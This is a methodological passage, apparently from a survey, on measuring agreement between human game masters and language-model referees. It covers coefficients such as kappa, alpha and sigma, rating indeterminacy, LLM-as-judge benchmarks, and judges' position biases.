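One way to capture such differences is to break each ruling into fields and measure agreement on each field. Take two longer rulings. A game master writes, "Roll for it, medium difficulty. If you miss, you pull down the trellis and the guard hears." A model writes, "It's a hard climb in the wet, so roll. If you fail, you twist an ankle and land on your friend." A coder, meaning a person who reads the rulings and fills in the fields, might record this:

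| Field | Game master | Model | How to measure agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll needed | Yes | Yes | Kappa |
| Difficulty | Medium | Hard | Weighted kappa and average difference |
| Who is affected | Climber, guard | Climber, friend | Jaccard overlap (here 1 in 3) |
| Lasting change to the world | Yes (trellis) | No | Kappa |

Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) note in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* that when answers are broken down like this, every annotator implicitly labels every small part, so nobody has to match the parts of one answer to the parts of another. However, if a ruling doesn't mention the guard, the guard may have noticed nothing, or the adjudicator may not have decided yet. The coding instructions need a rule for such gaps, and "not stated" is often the safest code. Difficulty can also be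 missing, since it can be compared only where both adjudicators ask for a roll. Each field's agreement figure should therefore be reported with the number of actions it is based on.

Besides pooling the fields or reporting them separately, an analyst can reduce each ruling to a single verdict before comparing, as Rao and Callison-Burch also describe. The strictest version counts a match only when every field matches. If agreement is 90 per cent on each of four fields, the share of whole rulings that match can range from 60 per cent, when the disagreements all fall on different actions, to 90 per cent, when they all fall on the same ones. Lasting changes may be so rare that a sample contains none. For such a field, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting the counts and marking the coefficient as not applicable, instead of dropping the field or entering a zero.

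Coding loses the connections between events. In one ruling the climber falls and the noise alerts the guard. In another the guard happens to look up and shouts, and the climber falls from fright. Both rulings get the same codes, but a player who had wrapped their boots in cloth would object only to the first. Coding also misses anything that has no field, such as whether the trellis belonged to the duke.

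The coders also disagree with one another, which usually lowers the measured agreement between adjudicators. Suppose a field is yes or no, both answers are equally common, and coders misread one ruling in ten. Even if the game master and the model always agree, the codes for their rulings will match only 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 when both codes are right, plus 0.1 × 0.1 when both are wrong). Two coders who read the same ruling would also match 82 per cent of the time, which is a kappa of 0.64. Under these assumptions, the measured kappa between the adjudicators is their true kappa multiplied by the coders' kappa, so a true kappa of 0.80 would be measured as 0.51.

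This calculation assumes that the coders' errors are independent. If one coder reads both rulings and assumes that any guard a ruling doesn't mention is unaware, the same error enters both sets of codes and can inflate agreement. Shuffling the rulings, hiding who wrote them and giving the two rulings on each action to different coders reduces this risk. A second coder should also code a share of the rulings, so that the coders' kappa for each field can be reported beside the adjudicators'.

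The adjudicators could fill in the fields themselves, which removes the coders' errors. But the form might change the rulings, because a game master who would have left the guard's reaction open now has to decide it.

### Measuring the distance between rulings

Krippendorff's alpha can compare whole rulings if the distance between any two of them can be measured as a number. The observed disagreement, Do, is again the average distance between rulings on the same action. Braylan and colleagues calculate the expected disagreement, De, as the average distance between answers to different items. In translation, for example, they treat an English translation of one Japanese sentence as a reasonable stand-in for a random translation of another.

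To work this out for the wall, we need a distance between rulings. We add 0.5 if two rulings disagree about whether the action works, and another 0.5 if they disagree about whether the guard notices. For comparison, we also use a plain text distance, which is the number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one ruling into the other, divided by the number of words in the longer one.

| Pair of rulings | Disagreement | Distance by events | Distance by words |
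|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Whether the guard sees the climber | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| A and C | None | 0 | 0.63 |
| B and C | Whether the guard sees the climber | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The word distance puts A closer to B than to C, even though B contradicts A about whether the guard sees you and C describes the same events as A. "The guard sees you" and "The guard does not see you" share most of their words, while C's "watchman" and "spots" count as complete mismatches.

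Calculating alpha requires at least one more action. Suppose the player then crosses a lit yard in a stolen uniform, and all three adjudicators write, "You cross the yard. The guard does not see you." The three distances between these rulings are zero. Measured by events, the six same-action distances average 0.17. Rulings A and C are each at distance 1 from the yard ruling and B is at 0.5, so the expected distance is their average, 0.83, and alpha is 1 − 0.17/0.83 = 0.80. Measured by words, the same-action average is 0.29, the expected distance is 0.53, and alpha is 0.45.

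Alpha by words can also move in the wrong direction. If C had been "You fall. The guard sees nobody", two of the three pairs would still disagree about the guard. Alpha by words would rise from 0.45 to 0.67 because C's wording would be so close to A's, while alpha by events would fall slightly, to 0.75.

Braylan and colleagues require a distance to work for answers to different items, which rules out one that only makes sense for climbs. It must also be the same in both directions and zero only for identical answers. The event distance meets this last condition only if "identical" refers to the events described, since A and C use different words. They also assume the triangle inequality (going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly) but did not study whether alpha needs it.

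One method gives partial credit to rulings with several consequences. It matches each consequence in one ruling to the nearest in the other and averages the distances, then does the same in the other direction and averages the two results. Suppose the human lists a noise and an injury, while the model lists a noise and an alarmed guard. If a noise and an alarmed guard are 0.5 apart and every other pair of different consequences is 1 apart, the two averages are 0.5 and 0.25, so the rulings are 0.375 apart. One minus the Jaccard overlap would give 0.67. However, several consequences can match the same one in the other ruling, so a ruling that mentions a clatter, a crash and a thud gets credit three times for one noise.

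#### Choosing a distance

The choice among more sophisticated text measures matters a great deal. Braylan and colleagues compared four such measures on 2,490 crowdsourced translations from Japanese into English. BLEU and GLEU count shared sequences of words, while BERTScore compares a language model's internal representations of the words.

| Distance | Alpha | Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 0.28 | 0.54 |
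| BLEU | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| GLEU | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Alpha ranges from 0.17 to 0.45 even though the translations are the same in every row. It is higher for word edits than for BLEU and GLEU, which earlier translation research had found to be better measures. An analyst therefore can't choose a distance by picking the one with the highest alpha, and an alpha for free-text rulings means little unless the paper names the distance.

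Braylan and colleagues propose sigma as an alternative to alpha because alpha compares only average distances. Sigma is the share of same-item distances that are smaller than 95 per cent of different-item distances. In two invented datasets that both have an alpha of 0.33, sigma is 0.26 where the two sets of distances overlap heavily and 0.98 where they hardly overlap. Sigma suits long narrative rulings better than coded ones. If each ruling consisted of two yes-or-no fields, many rulings on unrelated actions would be identical by chance, and sigma would underestimate agreement.

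Both coefficients can be too high when the rulings are prose, because any two rulings on the wall will resemble each other more than either resembles a ruling on a sea battle, simply because both are about a wall. Suppose rulings on the wall are 0.4 apart on average, rulings on unrelated actions are 0.9 apart, and rulings on other climbs are 0.5 apart. Alpha is then 0.56 if expected disagreement is calculated from unrelated actions, but 0.20 if it is calculated from other climbs. The second figure is closer to what a game designer needs to know, so it makes sense to calculate expected disagreement within each type of action.

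People could set all the distances by hand, but the work grows quickly. Five rulings on each of 100 actions make 1,000 pairs on the same action and more than 120,000 pairs on different ones. Nam et al. (2026), in *IDEAlign*, tested automatic measures of similarity on two sets of educational texts, one interpreting pupils' mathematical reasoning and the other giving feedback. Most of the measures missed the kinds of similarity that mattered to experts. A model judge did best, by 11 to 18 per cent, but still fell short of the experts, and Nam et al. recommend it for sorting cases before human review. If a model judge measures how far a model referee is from a human one, its errors affect the result as a coder's would, so people need to check a sample of its distances.

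### Letting adjudicators accept more than one ruling

A better distance still doesn't help if the same human would have accepted other rulings too. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem for model judges in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They use "rating indeterminacy" to mean that a single rater could consider more than one rating correct, because the item lacks context or the criterion is vague. The wet wall has both problems, because nobody said how high it is and "a chance of failing" doesn't specify how large a chance.

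Guerdan and colleagues distinguish forced-choice ratings, where the rater picks one option, from response-set ratings, where the rater picks every option that could reasonably apply. Researchers usually use forced choice and then combine several people's ratings into a single "gold" answer for the model to match.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Game masters are ruling on an attempt to climb a wall. Some would accept only a roll, some only automatic success, and some either. When forced to choose, those who accept either always ask for a roll. Across repeated runs, Model X holds each of these three views exactly as often as the game masters do, but when it accepts either ruling, it chooses automatic success. Model Y never accepts both.

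| | Accept only a roll | Accept only success | Accept either | Choose a roll under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game masters | 40% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Model X | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Model Y | 70% | 30% | 0% | 70% |

Under forced choice, Model Y appears to match the game masters perfectly, while Model X's most common verdict is the opposite of theirs. With response sets, Model X agrees with them better. Of the game masters, 70 per cent accept a roll and 60 per cent accept success. Model X accepts each at the same rate as the game masters, but Model Y accepts success only 30 per cent of the time. Guerdan and colleagues compare such acceptance rates by their mean squared error, which here is 0 for Model X and 0.045 for Model Y.

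Collecting more forced choices would not reveal the difference between the game masters' views and Model Y's, because both split 70 to 30. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model of how people rate, response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that the instructions provide an option for every combination of acceptable answers. For the wall, the task would need a third option, "either is fine", and an instruction to use it.

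Whoever runs the game can then decide how to handle borderline actions. A designer who wants a fast game might let an action succeed whenever at least half of game masters would accept success as an outcome. Under this rule, the climb succeeds if we use the response sets from the game masters or Model X, but not if we use Model Y's.

There is still a reasonable case for Model Y. If game masters do ask for a roll when in doubt at the table, Model Y will run games that feel more like theirs, and Model X will run easier ones. Forced choice measures whether a model reproduces people's habits, so it suits researchers simulating human referees. Response sets are better for measuring whether players would get rulings that game masters consider acceptable.

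#### How the choice changes the best judge

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that the judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31 per cent worse than those selected with response sets. They measured performance by how well a judge's ratings reproduce human decisions, such as which comments to remove, once the user has set a threshold. In an earlier version of the study, eight models rated comments for toxicity. Mistral Small ranked first by response sets but seventh by forced choice, which put Claude Sonnet 3.5 first. These models are now old, so the ranking has little practical use, but a similar reversal could happen with any set of judges that handle borderline cases differently.

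The main weakness is that Guerdan and colleagues modelled the human response sets instead of collecting them. For the toxicity ratings, they had to assume how often a person who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". An earlier draft shows how strongly the result depends on this assumption. The figures below give the share of decisions on which each judge matched the human ratings, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of raters would accept that label.

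| Assumed chance of also accepting "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Selecting the judge by agreement with the majority's forced choice gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 in every row, which was the wrong choice in the last two. Selecting by mean squared error on response sets gave Mistral Small in the first three rows, where it was much worse than Claude Sonnet 3.5. The new measure is therefore not necessarily safer, and we can't tell which row matches reality without knowing which answers the raters would have accepted.

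In the notes to the paper's code, Guerdan estimates that only about 100 items rated both ways are enough to reconstruct the response sets for the rest of a dataset reasonably well. Simulations in the earlier draft suggest that the number of raters matters more than the choice of statistic. Going from one human rating per item to three improved the selection of judges more than any other change Guerdan and colleagues tried. Decisions based on a single rating differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30 per cent of items. Careless rating distorted the ranking of judges less, because it affects all of them in much the same way.

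#### Applying response sets to prose

The method works only for a fixed list of options, so free-text rulings need an extra step. Researchers could have several game masters rule on each action, merge the rulings that describe the same events, and ask a separate panel which of the remaining rulings they would accept. The list would also include the model's ruling, without identifying it as the model's. The model's score would be the share of the panel that accepts its ruling, and the human baseline would be the average share for the game masters' rulings.

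A lenient panel would make this test too easy. If its members accept 95 per cent of all rulings, a careful referee and a careless one will get nearly the same score. Including a few deliberately bad rulings, such as one in which a guard watches the climber fall and goes back to sleep, helps show whether the panel is too lenient.

A model can also have a high acceptance score while consistently favoring one outcome. Suppose the panel would accept either success or failure on each of 100 borderline actions, and human game masters let about half succeed. A model that lets all 100 succeed has a perfect acceptance score, but its players have a much easier game. Reports should therefore give the model's overall success rate alongside its acceptance score. In a game with dice, that rate should be calculated from the chance of success each ruling gives, not from the results of the rolls.

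### Agreement on reasons

In *Beyond Agreement* (Cotoranu, 2026), two human cybersecurity experts and two language models evaluated 71 short technical explanations with the same rubric, each giving a rating and a written justification. The models' justifications were more alike in meaning than the experts', even when the two experts had given the same rating. Comparing only the ratings would have counted those cases as agreement.

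Cotoranu measured similarity of meaning with cosine similarity, which represents each text as a list of numbers and compares the directions of the two lists. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no similarity. Cotoranu also used entropy to compare how information was structured in each justification. Entropy is higher when the content is spread evenly over many elements than when a few elements make up most of the text. The models were steadier on this measure too.

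The study is exploratory, and two models and two experts are too few to generalize from. Similar justifications also don't show that the models' reasoning was better. Language models often write in a similar style, which could make their justifications look alike, and two experts who identify different faults in an explanation may be more useful than two models that identify the same one. Cosine similarity can also miss a negation, as word distance did for the guard.

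A referee's reasons may be more informative when coded as a list of the facts the referee relied on. Suppose a game master and a model both set a medium-difficulty roll. The game master's reasons are the wet stone and the climber's heavy pack, while the model's are the wet stone and the guard. They share one of the three facts cited, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33, although their rulings are identical.

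Researchers can then test the reasons by changing one fact at a time. If the guard leaves, only the model's difficulty should fall, and if the climber drops the pack, only the game master's should. If a model's ruling doesn't change when a fact it cited is removed, the stated reason probably didn't determine the ruling, however closely it resembled the human's. This test needs several runs of each version to allow for the model's noise floor.

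## How often model judges agree with people

The best-known figure for agreement between models and people, "over 80%", comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include mathematics, coding and role-play. For one question, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on pairs of answers. Each person voted on at least 20 questions, which gave about 3,000 votes in total.

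On the first question, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter slightly more often than two human voters agreed with each other (85 against 81 per cent excluding ties, 66 against 63 per cent including them). On the follow-up questions, GPT-4 no longer had this lead when ties were included (66 against 67 per cent).

The 85 per cent figure also depends on which answers people compared. The six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training in conversation, so many pairs had an obvious winner. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70 per cent of the time when the chatbots were closely matched and nearly 100 per cent of the time when they were most unequal. If a game consists mostly of borderline actions, 70 per cent is the better guide.

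Leaving out ties can also hide differences between judges. Zheng and colleagues ran a second comparison on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with voters 87 per cent of the time without ties and 64 per cent with them. Agreement fell from 84 to 53 per cent for Claude and from 83 to 54 per cent for GPT-3.5. These two judges changed their verdict more often than GPT-4 when the answers swapped places, and the study counted those cases as ties.

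In some of the disagreements, either answer may have been acceptable. When MT-Bench voters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanation. The voters considered it reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34 per cent. However, people may also give way to a fluent argument they would not have thought of themselves.

### Preferences and correctness

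Norman and colleagues provide a much more recent picture. Their 21 judges came from nine providers, and 118 runs in March and April 2026 produced about 541,000 judgments. Some of the runs measured consistency and bias, and the rest measured agreement on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Comparisons | What the judge must identify | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | The answer a person preferred | 0.38 (GPT-5.4-mini) | 0.51 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
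| RewardBench | 2,981 | The answer the benchmark lists as better | 0.62 (Qwen 3 8B) | 0.90 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| JudgeBench | 350 | The objectively correct answer | 0.27 (Mixtral 8x22B) | 0.88 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The judges' kappas on MT-Bench are lower than the others, but people do no better there. If chance agreement is one third, the human voters' agreement of 63 and 67 per cent with ties included corresponds to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.50. The 21 judges fall on either side of these values. A judge cannot score much higher, because the human votes it is compared with differ so much from one another. This is probably why a small model such as Qwen 3 8B, at 0.41, scores only 0.10 below the best judge.

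JudgeBench separates the judges far more clearly than MT-Bench does. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have kappas of 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench, but 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench. Over two years, these models became much better at recognising a correct answer, but how often they matched a person's preference hardly changed.

A referee has to recognise correct answers and also judge questions that are closer to preference. The distance an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours has a correct answer, which newer models are more likely to recognise. Whether a guard would look up at the wrong moment is closer to a preference. Results like those on MT-Bench can't show whether newer models have become better at that second kind of ruling, because disagreement between people would hide any improvement.

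The rankings also change between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B is 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. Eleven of the 21 judges move by at least four places between some pair of benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the top three on all of them. Some of this movement is noise. The margin of error on each MT-Bench kappa is about ±0.03, even if we treat the comparisons as independent, and the judges ranked 6th to 17th are all within about 0.03 of one another, so their order means little. The margin on JudgeBench is wider, roughly ±0.08, but the gaps between judges are also larger. Llama's kappa there is 0.28, compared with 0.72 for Kimi K2.5, which was just behind it on MT-Bench.

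Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted the models' built-in reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, to keep the judges comparable and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. They left Gemini 3.1 Pro a small reasoning allowance. Their settings list no restriction for MiniMax M2.7, which might explain some of its rise on JudgeBench. Reasoning should help most when the judge has to solve a problem to know which answer is right, so the JudgeBench figures probably understate what these models can do in normal use. The effect of reasoning on agreement about preferences is harder to guess.

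### Scoring against a reference answer

Agreement is much higher when the judge has a correct answer to compare with. *Judge's Verdict* tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets, which covered tasks such as reading comprehension and technical support. Three trained annotators and the models compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.80.

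The 36 models that passed the correlation test went on to a second stage, which compared each model's average kappa to the kappas between annotators. Twenty-seven models reached the top tier, which required an average kappa no more than one standard deviation below the human average.

*Judge's Verdict* calls four of the 27 models "super-consistent" because they scored more than one standard deviation above the human average. Their kappas were 0.80 to 0.81, barely above that average. Only one other model beat it, and the rest of the top tier had kappas as low as 0.75. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators, so the boundary is imprecise. Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753, while Mixtral 8x7B failed with 0.754.

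A kappa of 0.80 is not a realistic target for a referee. A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether two texts say the same thing, and doesn't need to know the subject well enough to answer the question. Judging without one is a different task. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, had the highest kappa of the 54 models in *Judge's Verdict* but the lowest of the 21 on JudgeBench, where it had to work out for itself which answer was correct.

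Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect within a single model. GPT-4 judged answers to ten mathematics questions, with the answers to each shown in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when it first solved the problem separately and used its own solution as a reference. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems but was misled by the wrong answers it was judging. A player's confident account of why a plan works might similarly mislead a referee.

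A reference answer for the wet wall would be something like "roll, medium difficulty; on a failure, the climber falls and makes a noise". A model could easily check whether another referee's ruling matched this, but nobody has made such reference rulings for open-ended actions. Reference material, such as a table of ship speeds for the carrier, can still help with parts of a ruling.

The human baseline in *Judge's Verdict* is also unusually high. The annotators practised on 350 tasks and had to reach 80 per cent accuracy before their work counted. Game masters rarely train together like this, so they would probably agree less often even if they had reference answers.

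### Differences between tasks and raters

A model that matches people on one task may fail to match them on another. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 datasets of human judgements. They call the collection JUDGE-BENCH, which is unrelated to JudgeBench. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 on datasets with fixed categories and an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 on graded ones. These averages hide enormous variation:

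| What people judged | Statistic | GPT-4o | Human upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of generated recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Whether a reply fits a telephone conversation | Spearman | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Graded qualities of chat replies (Topical Chat) | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Yes-or-no qualities of the same replies | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
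| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

Some of the low scores come from refusals. Models often declined to judge sensitive material, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each invalid response with a random one. On DICES-990, the six models they report in detail all had a kappa below zero, which means the models matched people less often than chance would predict. Refusals cannot explain these negative values, because random answers would give a kappa near zero.

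The human upper bound is the average agreement between one rater and the combined verdict of all the raters, usually three. This is a harder standard than agreement between two people, because each rater's own answer is part of the combined verdict. Suppose three people each give the right yes-or-no answer 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Any two of them agree 68 per cent of the time, but each agrees with the majority of the three 84 per cent of the time. A model that is also right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, agrees with that majority only 74 per cent of the time. The model would appear ten points worse than the people although it is equally accurate. This effect could account for a modest shortfall, such as the one for telephone conversations, but not for the one on Topical Chat.

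On graded judgements, every model in JUDGE-BENCH correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models also pick up. All the models also agreed with people more about human-written text than about machine-written text, so agreement may be somewhat higher in games with human players than in simulations where models write the actions.

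In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compare pairs of chatbot answers to 25 requests for advice in their own field. GPT-4 and ten lay people for each field made the same comparisons.

| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
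| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |

The experts' explanations suggest why GPT-4 agreed with them less. They looked for advice that could do harm, and GPT-4 often missed it. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts worried that the detail would overwhelm a patient.

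These percentages rest on very few questions. All the GPT-4 figures are multiples of 4 per cent, as they would be if each figure compared GPT-4's verdict with one pooled human verdict on each of 25 questions. In that case, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert made it agree with people on one more question in each field, and its agreement with experts differed from its agreement with lay people by four or five questions. The direction of this difference is more convincing than its size, because JUDGE-BENCH shows the same pattern across many datasets.

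Later models have done better on at least one specialist task. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to score how well people communicated in clinical conversations. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the human consensus and an absolute-agreement intraclass correlation of 0.75, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.64 to 0.83. The researchers also compared each human rater with the consensus of the others, and GPT-5.4's agreement was within the upper range of the human raters' agreement. They had chosen GPT-5.4 from several models partly because it performed well on the human ratings, so the results may slightly overstate its agreement with people.

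This result does not overturn the earlier one, because scoring empathy and clarity is a different task from noticing that dietary advice is dangerous. Progress on JudgeBench suggests that current models would miss fewer factual errors than GPT-4 did. Only repeating the test with dietitians and psychologists would show whether current models agree with experts as closely as experts agree with one another.

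Models also tend to agree with each other more than with people. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, one human rater's scores correlated at 0.72 and 0.69 with those of the two other people, and at 0.70, 0.65 and 0.59 with those of three small commercial models. The models' scores correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.86. Models that agree on a ruling may therefore share a tendency that human referees lack, so their agreement cannot replace a human baseline.

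### Role-play, teamwork and exercises

A few studies come closer to refereeing because the models judge what people or characters did in an open-ended situation. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games*, Zhong, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models to play a game in which each player has a role and the group tries to identify a murderer. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the play, and Zhong and colleagues compared the judges' average scores with human scores on 100 samples of each of two tasks.

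In the first task, the judges used a reference answer to score explanations of how and why the murderer acted. In the second, they scored how coherent and natural the role-play was, without a reference answer. The Spearman correlation between the judges' scores and people's scores was 0.71 for explanations and 0.62 for role-play. The model judges also agreed with each other more on explanations, with a kappa of 0.58, compared with 0.47 for role-play. These results are consistent with reference answers making judging easier, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

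Averaging over three judges raises these correlations, and correlations don't show whether one judge consistently scores higher than another. On the ten-point role-play scale, 14 per cent of the scores differed by about three points or more, and a player would notice if a new referee were often that much more generous than the last. The published bands of differences run from −1 to above 4. If these differences are signed, all the large ones went in the same direction, but Zhong and colleagues don't say whether people or models gave the higher scores.

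In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) had 188 people work on group tasks with AI teammates for about 30 minutes at a time, which gave 373 usable conversations. One model wrote all the teammates' lines and could start an argument to see how the person handled it. Two education experts scored conflict resolution and project management from 1 to 4, or recorded that there was too little evidence to score.

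The scoring model, Gemini 3.0, rated each of the person's turns 20 times. If any rating was "no evidence", the turn counted as having none. Otherwise it received the most common rating. Globerson and colleagues then fitted a regression that converted these ratings into a score for the whole conversation, using the experts' scores for the other conversations. Kappa between the two experts ranged from 0.45 to 0.64, and the model's agreement with the experts was similar.

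That result applies to the whole procedure, including the regression, which can correct for a model that is consistently harsh or lenient. A model used as a referee without adjustment would lack this correction, and adding it would require human rulings on many similar actions.

A model's agreement with people is also less informative when the people hardly agree with each other. In *CLARA* (2026), human raters scored ten group discussions on seven dimensions. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.64 overall, 0.73 for conflict, 0.11 for context and −0.09 for compatibility. Adding a model as another rater did not lower agreement, but the human raters already agreed no better than chance on compatibility, so the model's scores on that dimension could have been arbitrary.

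*Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2026) examined the setting closest to a refereed exercise. In two 90-minute tabletop exercises, 81 participants in 24 teams dealt with a simulated cyberattack. They discussed what to do, used simulated tools, and sent emails to characters played by the instructors. One team declined to take part in the research, which left 23 teams.

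Two instructors gave each team's written communication a 0, 1 or 2 on three aspects, and models scored it with the same rubric. GPT-4o often disagreed with the instructors, while GPT-5.2 had considerably lower error. The comparison covers only 69 scores, three for each of 23 teams. A script used the exercise platform's records to award points for milestones, such as blocking a malicious website, and the instructors decided how the characters replied, so the models didn't decide whether the teams' actions worked.

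In all four of these studies, the model scored behaviour after the event, so its scores did not affect what the participants faced next. The agreement figures from *AgentJudgeBench* for logs of AI agents' actions are between model judges, which may agree with one another and still disagree with people.

### Which figures can be compared

| Task | Study | People with people | Model with people or label | Statistic |
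|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chatbot answer, no ties | Zheng and colleagues | 81% | 85% | Percent agreement |
| The same, with ties | Zheng and colleagues | 63% | 66% | Percent agreement |
| The same, with 21 newer judges | Norman and colleagues | About 0.45–0.50, from the original votes | 0.38–0.51 | Kappa |
| Objectively correct answer | Norman and colleagues | None (fixed labels) | 0.27–0.88 | Kappa |
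| Match with a reference answer | *Judge's Verdict* | 0.80 | 0.75–0.81 in the top tier | Kappa |
| Better dietary advice | Szymanski and colleagues | 75% | 64% | Percent agreement |
| Better mental health advice | Szymanski and colleagues | 72% | 60% | Percent agreement |
| Grammar and translation | *M-GATE* | 0.69–0.72 | 0.59–0.70 for one rater | Pearson |
| Teamwork in conversation | Globerson and colleagues | 0.45–0.64 | Similar | Kappa, weighted for scores |
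| Murder-mystery explanations | Zhong and colleagues | – | 0.71 | Spearman |
| Murder-mystery role-play | Zhong and colleagues | – | 0.62 | Spearman |

The safest comparison is within a row, between people's agreement with one another and the model's agreement with them. Even then, both figures need to measure agreement with the same kind of verdict. That may not be true of the rows for dietary and mental health advice, if GPT-4 was compared with the experts' pooled verdict while the experts were compared with one another individually. A pooled verdict is usually easier to match than a single person's, so GPT-4's real shortfall could be larger than it looks.

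The first row and the two advice rows can also be compared with each other, because in all three GPT-4 chose between two answers and chance agreement was about 50 per cent. GPT-4's agreement with the specialists in the advice rows was 21 and 25 percentage points lower than its agreement with people in the first row. Part of that gap could be because MT-Bench contains many pairs in which one answer is clearly better. But GPT-4 agreed with lay people 80 per cent of the time on the specialists' questions, so most of the gap seems to come from who was judging.

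The two rows from Norman and colleagues use the same judges and statistic, so they show how the judges' ranking and the spread of their scores change between tasks. The scores themselves are harder to compare, because measuring against people's preferences limits how high judges can score in one row, while the other row uses fixed labels and has no such limit.

The correlations are not comparable with the kappas, because a correlation ignores whether a judge consistently scores lower than people do. The same kappa can also mean different things in different studies. A model with a kappa of 0.55 would be about as good as a second expert at scoring teamwork, but it would rank near the bottom of the 54 models in *Judge's Verdict*.

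## Preferences for position, length and style

A model judge may favour the answer it reads first, the longer answer, or the one with headings and bullet points. Such a preference lowers the model's agreement with people only if people don't share it. If game masters also find a neatly formatted plan more convincing, a model that rewards neatness will match them better than one that ignores it. To tell how much a model's preference affects agreement, a study must therefore also measure people's preference on the same texts, and few studies have done so.

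Most of the evidence comes from pairwise comparisons like those on MT-Bench. Researchers isolate a preference by changing only one feature that should not matter and counting how often the judge's verdict changes.

### Position

Researchers test for position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. One common measure is the flip rate, which is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. The other is the first-position win rate minus one half. Each answer comes first once, so a judge that ignores order picks the first answer exactly half the time.

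Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs in both orders, and each flips on 20. Judge P picks the first answer both times on all 20. Over its 200 verdicts it picks the first answer 120 times, so its position bias is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. Judge Q picks the first answer both times on ten of its flipped pairs and the second both times on the other ten, so its position bias is 0. Despite this difference, the flips limit both judges to matching a fixed set of human verdicts at most 90 per cent of the time. Reversals between repeat runs limit agreement in the same way.

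Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench for all 21 of their judges, ignoring its direction, and flip rates for 17 of them. They also measured how well each judge repeated its own verdicts, using Krippendorff's alpha. Here are some of the results:

| Judge | Position bias | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | – | – | – |
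| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

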